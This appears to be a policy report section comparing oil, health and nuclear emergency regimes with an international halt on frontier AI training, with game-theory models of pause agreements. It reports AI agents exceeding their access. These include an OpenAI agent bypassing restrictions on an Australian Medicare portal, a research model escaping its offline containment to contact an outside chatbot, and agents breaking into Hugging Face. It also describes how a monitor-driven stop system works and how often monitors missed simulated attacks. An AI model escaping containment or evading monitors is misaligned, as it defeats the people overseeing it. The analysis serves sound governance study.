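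When the United States accepted the International Health Regulations in 2006, it entered a reservation saying that it would carry them out in a manner consistent with its federal system. Where a duty to build health capacities fell to the states, the federal government promised only to recommend that they fulfill it. Washington therefore needed the states' help to keep some of its promises to other countries about laboratories and disease surveillance.

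Canada had a similar problem with information during SARS. The federal government reported to the WHO, but Ontario had the patients and most of the data. An inquiry led by David Naylor found in 2003 that the two governments lacked clear agreements on sharing data, which made it harder for Canada to show the WHO that it was controlling the outbreak. A national contact point in this position can receive the WHO's questions but may not have the data to answer them.

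Germany changed its law more than a year into the COVID-19 pandemic. State leaders had agreed in March 2021 to tighten restrictions wherever weekly infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people, but some states did not follow through. In April the federal parliament made the restrictions automatic in any district above that level for three days in a row, so local politicians could no longer ignore the threshold. The Constitutional Court upheld the main measures that November.

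Dividing power between national and state governments also lets states adapt measures to local conditions and limits the damage from a bad national decision. But a national government that promises other countries a uniform response needs either the authority to impose one or a prior agreement with its states.

### Rejecting, reserving and leaving

WHO regulations bind every member that does not object in time, whereas most treaty amendments bind only the countries that accept them. A country can reject an amendment or enter a reservation, which excludes or limits part of it. If at least a third of the other countries object to a reservation and the country keeps it, the WHO's assembly can decide whether the reservation defeats the purpose of the rules. Because silence counts as consent, the 2024 amendments could take effect in 182 countries without a separate vote in each.

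The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments threatened national control over health policy. The text gives that objection little support, because the WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. The government had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but said the amendments would have bound the country anyway. It is unclear whether the unamended regulations still bind it, because they explain how non-members can join but not what happens when a member leaves the WHO.

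The WHO's constitution has no provision for withdrawal. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues for the current year. Trump gave notice in July 2020, but the one-year delay allowed President Biden to cancel the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump began the process again in January 2025, and the WHO could not stop the United States from leaving a year later with about $260 million in unpaid dues.

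Leaving the WHO changed the United States' legal duties less than it changed what the WHO could offer other countries. Even as a member, the United States could have ignored the WHO's advice against travel bans in May 2026. But when it left, the WHO lost its largest contributor and direct access to many American experts.

### Will the United States leave the IEA?

The United States has threatened to leave the IEA since July 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it would either reform the agency or withdraw. He objected to climate policy, not emergency oil. That November, the agency restored a forecast based on current policies, which it had not published since 2020. *The International Energy Agency gets realistic*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, credits Wright for the change.

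In February 2026 Wright gave the agency a year to drop its work on net-zero emissions, according to AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). Carbon Brief reports that ministers left climate change off their list of priorities that week and failed to agree on a joint statement for the first time in nine years.

War closed most of the Strait of Hormuz nine days after that meeting ended, and the United States joined the collective action that followed. Wright nonetheless repeated the threat in September, though he said he strongly preferred reform. The United States was still a member in early December.

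The threat has therefore changed the agency's agenda without yet damaging its emergency system. A US departure would be much more serious. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding, according to Offshore Engineer, and the largest share of any release. The treaty requires 12 months' notice, so if the United States gave notice when Wright's deadline expires in February 2027, it would remain bound until February 2028. After that, the president could still sell oil from the reserve, because a severe supply interruption is a separate legal ground for a sale. But the antitrust defence and the power to send companies' oil to other members would lose their purpose, since both depend on the IEA programme.

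### Powers to have in place beforehand

| Power or protection | What happened with or without it |
|---|---|
| A finding that one official can make before the full damage arrives | Biden could order oil sales in March 2022 on the basis of an expected shortage. |
| Authority to order companies to act in the kind of crisis that governments expect | The American power to redirect companies' oil is unavailable during collective actions. |
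| Authority to restrict use | The American rationing power expired in 1981, and Congress repealed the conservation plans in 2000. |
| Legal categories broad enough for new dangers | Bush had to add SARS to the quarantine list in 2003, but the broader 2014 category already covered COVID-19. |
| Antitrust protection for the measures governments actually plan to use | The IEA could not consult American companies on its 1990–91 release plan. |
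| Protection that cannot expire during an emergency | Congress renewed the antitrust defence just in time during the Gulf crisis. |
| Rules for broken contracts and a place to settle disputes | American law protects companies that break contracts to share oil, but the IEA's arbitration centre does not cover stock releases. |
| National authority over states or provinces, or an agreement with them | Canada lacked clear data-sharing agreements during SARS, and Germany imposed uniform restrictions only in April 2021. |
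| A notice period before a country can leave | Biden cancelled the first American withdrawal from the WHO before it took effect. |

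## Which parts of a standby regime exist for AI in late 2026?

By late 2026 most parts of a standby regime exist for AI in some form, but they don't yet work together as a system. European and American laws require companies to report serious incidents, the United States and China have announced a channel for warnings, and at least one large developer can cut off its research models within a minute of deciding to. The biggest gap is legal power over training. Existing powers mostly apply when a company releases a model, and no treaty obliges governments to carry out an AI halt, a coordinated stop to the training of frontier models.

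### Thresholds without a common alarm

Like the oil-sharing treaty, the EU's AI Act has a numerical trigger. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notice identifies who is training a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous. The developer must then test the model and reduce its risks, but it can carry on training.

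Other thresholds depend on what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" call for more oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The red lines come close to a trigger for a halt, but the framework is voluntary, and a developer that crossed a red line would have no duty to tell a foreign government.

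### Who has to report an AI incident?

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for some other harms. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This sensibly addresses the fear of blame that has slowed warnings about outbreaks, though customers or investors may still react to a report.

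California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Chinese regulations also require incident reports, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Those reports would have given the federal government some of the information it needs for a halt. The order lasted less than 15 months because a new president could revoke it without Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025.

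The new deadlines are more precise than the Notification Convention's "forthwith", but companies report to the regulator that set the deadline. These rules don't require a company to warn a foreign government whose systems its model has damaged.

### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows why that matters. In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got around restrictions on a government portal for Medicare statistics. The government learned of this only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

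California's law probably did not require a report, because its definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Any required report would have gone to California's emergency services office. If OpenAI had instead told the US government immediately, no AI treaty would have required it to pass the warning on to the Australian government.

The dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. A reporting deadline can limit only the time between discovery and warning, so a notification regime for AI would also need companies to monitor their own agents closely.

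### A hotline and a promise of alerts

After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls the channel an "incident reporting hotline" in a footnote to an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It connects the two countries with the most advanced developers, so it could carry many of the warnings that would matter most. But a hotline alone does not oblige either country to use it. The health and nuclear contact points suggest that its usefulness also depends on whether somebody answers at night and whether that person is allowed to report what the country knows.

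Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The company signatures still have some value because a developer will usually know about an incident before its government does.

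Neither arrangement existed when governments had to deal with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices in Paris, and the European Commission ordered the company to preserve documents. xAI then blocked such images, but only where they were illegal. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls this an easy case, since no country protects images of child abuse, and blames the patchy result on the lack of channels for a fast joint response.

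That diagnosis is only partly convincing. Governments reacted within days and could read about one another's actions in the news, so they mainly lacked a shared measure that each had the legal power to impose. The article identifies one existing channel, the 24-hour network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Police could use it when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, but it serves criminal investigations and has no role in deciding whether to stop training.

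### Who can order a stop?

**European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

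These powers do not clearly cover training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Code calls for developers to evaluate models at set points throughout their life, including during development. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only internally could argue that the Commission had no authority over it. The Commission would still have leverage over any company that wanted to keep selling its other models in Europe.

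**United States.** The federal government has already forced a frontier model offline, but it improvised the process. In June 2026 Amazon warned officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model that could expose its hacking abilities. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos, and imposed export controls so strict that the company withdrew both entirely. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

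The episode shows that the US government can act faster than any of the older regimes when it wants to. But without a procedure, nobody had settled who should decide or what evidence would be enough, and the warning arrived through a personal connection. Export controls are also an awkward basis for stopping a training run that stays inside an American data centre, because they govern who may receive a technology.

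In other cases the government has relied on consent. Later that month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

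**China.** Developers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so regulators can keep a model off the market. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. China's Emergency Response Law may provide a broader power, since it lets authorities close sites and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse. This might cover a data centre, but the law was developed in response to floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, and applying it to a training run would stretch it.

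Powers that apply only when a model is released miss a growing share of the risk. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that unreleased models can leak or be misused inside a company, and that there will be pressure to rush any checks required before a launch. She proposes that outsiders assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whether or not the company plans to release them. Regular assessments would also give a government a chance to spot a dangerous training run before it ended.

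### Proposals for a power over training

In June Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)), and in November he outlined legislation that would also let it block risky training. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

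This would give the United States much of the domestic authority it needs for a halt, but Amodei does not want one. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The law he describes would let officials stop a particular run for a particular reason. In a halt, they would have to stop every run above a ceiling, including runs by companies that had passed all their tests, and the law might not allow that. The American power to redirect companies' oil is limited in the same way, because the president can't use it in the crises that members actually face.

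People also disagree about who should write such rules. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI said regulation "should never come from industry". These objections are a good reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan, but they do not count against the power itself, which would also apply to Anthropic.

Congress had passed no standby law for AI by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American AI legislation as largely stalled but thinks that could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. In August, some lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Rep. Lieu's website.

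### OpenAI stops its own training

The best evidence about stopping AI in practice comes from an incident at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models found a gap in the controls that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. In TechSpot's account, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

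OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until 1 October. It restarted after fixing the faults and testing the repairs, but abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh run. The company had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

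1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for computing power to produce output, the software checks whether it still has permission.
4. The software refuses, and the model can't continue.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Stopping is therefore the default, just as activation is the default under the oil-sharing treaty once the agency's staff have made a finding. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a similar rule at OpenAI, where staff must pause a suspicious agent unless they establish within 30 minutes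 that the alarm is false.

If the system had worked this way in September, with the same alert leading straight to a stop order, the model would have stopped about 16 minutes after its escape instead of 2 hours and 48 minutes. Detection would have taken most of those 16 minutes. It is also the less reliable step. In tests of Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

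Control Room also stops output, which does not always stop training. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding a model's better attempts at tasks, so cutting off its output ends the run. The earlier stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of existing text, does not depend on output in the same way. OpenAI would presumably stop that stage by other means, such as shutting down the job on its chips.

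### From one company to several countries

OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can interrupt frontier training for 11 days and then resume, with losses it was willing to accept. The incident was also useful because it revealed that the automatic stop failed the first time it was needed. A government could reasonably require every large developer to have such a system and to prove that it works.

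The pause is much weaker evidence about a halt across countries. OpenAI knew which jobs it was running, controlled the software that could stop them and had its own reasons to use it. A foreign government would start with none of these advantages. It would have to find the training runs, persuade or compel their owners to stop, and check that they had not restarted. The 35 seconds are also counted from when someone gives the order, and in an international halt, agreeing to give it would probably take most of the time. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Governments could make such evidence a condition for ending a halt, but they would need to agree on who judges it.

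Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the same city, did not stop at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that days before OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. In November, after OpenAI had resumed, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Between OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement could be difficult.

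### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to coordinate also risk a lawsuit. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and Altman and other leaders backed him. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

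The suit could make company lawyers cautious about the private, detailed talks that preparing for a halt would require, although its claims are only allegations and saying in public that everyone should slow down is very different from secretly agreeing to limit supply. AI companies have no equivalent of the statutory defence that Congress gave oil companies for their emergency work. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

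Guidance may be enough for exchanging safety research. It is less likely to reassure a company that could be sued by its rivals' customers for joining a planned stop, which is why a letter from Brussels did not satisfy the oil companies. If governments ordered a halt by law, companies would face less risk, but they would still need to discuss beforehand how to carry it out.

### People and practice

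The most obvious source of experts is the national AI institutes, which test models for their governments. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada all have one, and many of them belong to an international network. Members have tested models together, so they have some experience of comparing methods. Just Security's article proposes turning the network into a rapid-response system that includes China, with binding commitments to share data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. That system would be more like the WHO's secure website for outbreaks than a standing roster, because it would share information rather than send experts.

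Anthropic now also hosts embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei says the White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. They could learn how a company trains its models without having a stake in its success, which would ease the problem of borrowing inspectors from a rival. They would be more useful in a halt if governments agreed in advance to let them confirm to other countries that training had stopped.

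China has the most explicit emergency plan. Its national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out measures for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. China uses the same four phases for natural disasters, so local officials already know the structure. But the guidelines are advice to companies that provide AI services. Zhang and colleagues also judge that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped.

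Governments have held at least one related exercise. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry talk through a security incident involving an AI system. This was useful practice for dealing with a hacked or misbehaving product, but in an exercise for a halt, a minister would have to act on ambiguous evidence and order companies to stop training. Inspectors from another country would then have to confirm that the companies had stopped. Governments may have rehearsed something like this in private. Mengesha warns that without such preparation, companies and officials will either hold the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis or enter them without knowing how the others reason.

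| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EU computing threshold; companies' own risk tiers; Chinese severity levels | A shared condition for stopping training |
| Notification | Deadlines in the EU Code, California and New York; reporting rules in China | A duty to warn other affected countries |
| Contact | US–China incident channel; alerts promised in the Paris Call | Deadlines, and a network that includes all the main countries and developers |
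| Power to stop | EU market restrictions; American export controls; Chinese checks before release | Clear authority to stop training |
| Means of stopping | OpenAI's Control Room | Similar systems that outsiders have tested at every large developer, and proof for other countries that training has stopped |
| People | National AI institutes; embedded evaluators at Anthropic | A roster of inspectors with agreed access abroad |
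| Exercises | CISA's 2024 discussion of an AI security incident | A publicly documented rehearsal of a joint halt |
| Antitrust protection | Voluntary talks at the companies' own risk | A legal defence or official guidance for planning a joint stop |

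## Where does the comparison with an AI halt break down?

The comparison breaks down most seriously over rivalry. IEA members share a loss caused by someone else, and none would gain power over the others by refusing to help. A country that secretly kept training during an AI halt, however, might gain a great deal. A halt would also stop profitable work, depend on disputed judgements about danger and have no natural end. But few companies train frontier models and even fewer make the chips, so governments have points of control that they lack for oil or viruses.

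Critics have raised many of these objections to a different precedent, nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics cited there point out that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that governments don't share the kind of alarm about it that followed Hiroshima. These objections also apply to the three standby regimes, though not always as strongly.

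### Stopping work instead of adding supplies

An oil release puts more oil on the market, and the companies that handle it get paid. A PHEIC warns other countries, and the Assistance Convention provides for sending experts. An AI halt would instead require some of a country's most valuable companies to stop building their next product. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 treaty proposal, concedes that its plan would forgo useful AI abilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

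The closest match to a halt in the three regimes is the compulsory cut of 7 or 10 per cent in oil consumption, which IEA members have never activated. Even that would leave at least 90 per cent of normal consumption, whereas a halt would stop every training run above the ceiling. Governments closed much of their economies in 2020, but each decided for itself, and most could already see hospitals filling up. Advocates of a halt want governments to act before the harm is visible.

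Other treaties have stopped profitable work, and the 2025 proposal relies on them. The US Congress carried out the Montreal Protocol by banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and in 1998 it passed a law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. These cases show that a treaty can bind private firms through national law. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, and poison gas was not their main business.

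AI companies would have a partial substitute, because they could keep selling their existing models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, assumes that a leading developer working at full speed uses half of its computing power for research on stronger models. In a halt, that computing power could serve customers instead, which would reduce the loss, though not for investors who had paid for the next model.

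### Rivals can gain by carrying on

An IEA member that kept its oil to itself in a crisis would be more comfortable than its allies, but it would not come to dominate them. Governments have reasons to hide an outbreak or a reactor accident, including the fear of travel bans, but neither event makes a country stronger. AI is different if governments care about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

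security = own capability − (rivalry × rival's capability)

If rivalry is greater than zero, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances, even though its own AI is as good as before. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, made the same objection in plainer terms. It said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

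Gan illustrates the problem with a numerical example in which two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. If both make the same choice, each can expect half of that 4. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's result, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all the benefits is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

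| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A gets more by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had paused.

Verification changes this by making cheating a gamble. Suppose A secretly advances and B finds out in time to restart its own programme. The two countries are then racing, and A gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth:

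*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2

Cheating would stop being profitable when *q*, each country's chance of catching the other in time, reaches about 32 per cent, because the expected payoff from cheating then falls to 2.5, the value of honest pausing. In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by about 0.86 at the start of the pause, which leaves 1.64, still better than racing.

This is encouraging, but a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Verification does not guarantee a pause either, because each country will still race if it expects the other to. It must also detect cheating early enough to matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much a country improves its chance of winning by breaking it first, and favours designs that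 make a large lead hard to build.

The three standby regimes offer little help with verifying a halt, which would need far more intrusive checks than any of them provides. Neither the health rules nor the accident conventions give anyone a right to inspect a country against its will. The IEA reviews its members every five years, which is often enough for oil stocks because a member that falls short mainly endangers itself.

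### How much depends on the payoffs

The numbers in the table are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Other reasonable numbers produce a different game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if they both develop AI unsafely, but only 1 each if they both play safe. Playing safe together becomes the better choice overall only if the accumulated risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. If two governments thought the risk was lower than that, neither would want an agreement to play safe, so inspectors to protect it would be no use.

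Greater danger can turn the problem into one of trust. Suppose a lone advance in Gan's example is as dangerous as a race, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 20. Advancing alone is then worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Neither country wants to cheat any more, but each will still race if it doubts that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues find a similar result in their model. If states fear a catastrophe even more than this, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Racing is most likely in their model when the two countries are nearly level, because cutting safety slightly could decide who wins.

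They think governments are moving towards a pause, citing expert warnings and opinion polls that show growing concern. This is weak evidence of what a president would do when told that a rival was six months behind. Their model also omits a way in which greater danger can make a pause harder to enforce. When Gan assumes that a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until safety research has made a race less dangerous.

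Rivalry is therefore a strong objection to copying the oil regime, but it does not prove that a halt is impossible. Much depends on how dangerous each government believes AI is, and that is the hardest factor to measure.

### What would governments count?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside but had a different arrangement of warheads. No comparable measurement would settle whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside these models, but the paper argues that their methods do not yet produce evidence the whole field would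 accept.

The oil, health and nuclear regimes also rely on judgement, even for the IEA's 7 per cent threshold, but their officials normally start from something that has already happened, such as missing cargoes or sick patients. Officials deciding whether to halt AI might have only test results and a disputed forecast.

Supporters of a halt reply that governments can measure computing power instead. The 2025 proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require approval for runs above 10²². The proposal says it would be better to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

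Computing power becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve. The proposal cites a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a model trained at the ceiling in two years could match one that takes nine times as much computation today. A single invention can have almost as large an effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Officials might therefore have to keep lowering the ceiling, even with limits on research.

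A computing limit can show whether somebody has broken a halt, but not when one should start. For that, governments would still need to agree on the danger, or at least on who decides. The oil treaty let agency staff make the finding. Governments might accept a similar arrangement for AI, but they have much more to lose from a mistaken halt than from a mistaken estimate of lost oil.

### Is any treaty fast enough?

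*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that nuclear governance took decades to build and still has large gaps, and doubts that AI will leave as much time. Once built, though, the standby regimes can be activated much faster. In 2026 the IEA and the WHO each acted within two weeks, and activating oil sharing can take up to 24 days.

Whether a 24-day procedure is fast enough depends on when governments act. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. On Gan's scale, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. The procedure would take up little of the first 15 months but about a quarter of the last three. The scenario is an assumption, but in any forecast where AI speeds up its own development,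 governments have less time the longer they wait.

Carrying out the decision could take longer still. The 2025 proposal gives countries 120 days to locate all but the smallest clusters of AI chips and bring them into monitored data centres, which is longer than the last three months of Gan's scenario. Governments could order the largest runs to stop long before they had found every chip, and according to the proposal, intelligence agencies would probably locate big data centres within days or weeks. The proposal also discusses dealing with the largest sites in the first ten days, but says a staged process would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

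The proposal's other deadlines are much shorter than those of older treaties. A country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the governing council ordered an inspection of a suspected site, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve such an inspection. Either could block one on its own territory, so the 24-hour deadline would never start. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and inspectors at declared data centres, but the oil treaty handles this problem better because a finding takes effect unless a large majority votes to stop it.

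### When would a halt end?

Most oil and health emergencies subside, although the polio emergency has lasted for more than a decade. An AI halt would not remove the danger that prompted it. Developers would still know how to train the models, and unless governments also limited chip production, they would have more computing power every month.

Advocates therefore propose conditions for resuming. Roussel and colleagues recount that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The 2025 proposal suggests that researchers should have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also mentions controls on misuse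 and a single, globally monitored development project.

These are sensible aims but poor triggers, because they don't specify how much consensus is enough or who would measure it. Since the United States and China would each have a veto, either could keep the halt going after the other thought it safe to resume. If the halt instead lapsed unless members renewed it, one impatient country could end it. Governments would have to choose between these risks when they drafted the agreement, before they knew which of them would be ahead.

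Gan shows why a long pause might not last until the conditions are met. During a pause, the follower stays just as far behind the leader, but its computing power keeps growing. If it cheats later, it catches up sooner, so the leader has less time to notice and respond. Monitoring must become more intensive to compensate, and eventually it costs more than the countries gain from pausing.

| Months into the pause | Months for a cheating follower to catch up | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
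|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, although the countries planned to pause for 36. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would join. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would make the pause more valuable and extend the agreement to about 25 months. The exact durations mean little because the inputs are guesses, but the pressure to end the pause early would exist whenever computing power kept growing.

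Limiting chip production would ease that pressure. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify because chip factories are so large and costly. The 2025 proposal would let its council cap annual production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. Either measure would also deprive people of chips for harmless uses.

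A longer pause could be much safer, but only if the first country to finish developing the technology can also end the danger from the other's programme. Under that assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulations from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. If the second country carries on regardless, the chance falls only to 79 per cent. A halt that ended without an agreement on what to do next might therefore achieve very little.

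### Learning from failure

The oil regime improved after things went wrong in 1979, the health rules after SARS and the nuclear system after Fukushima. If an AI halt failed, there might be no second chance to improve it.

The 2025 proposal makes the strongest version of this objection. It accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. But it argues that a single country building a superintelligence outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If so, four failures in half a century, a reasonable record for the NPT, would be disastrous for an AI halt.

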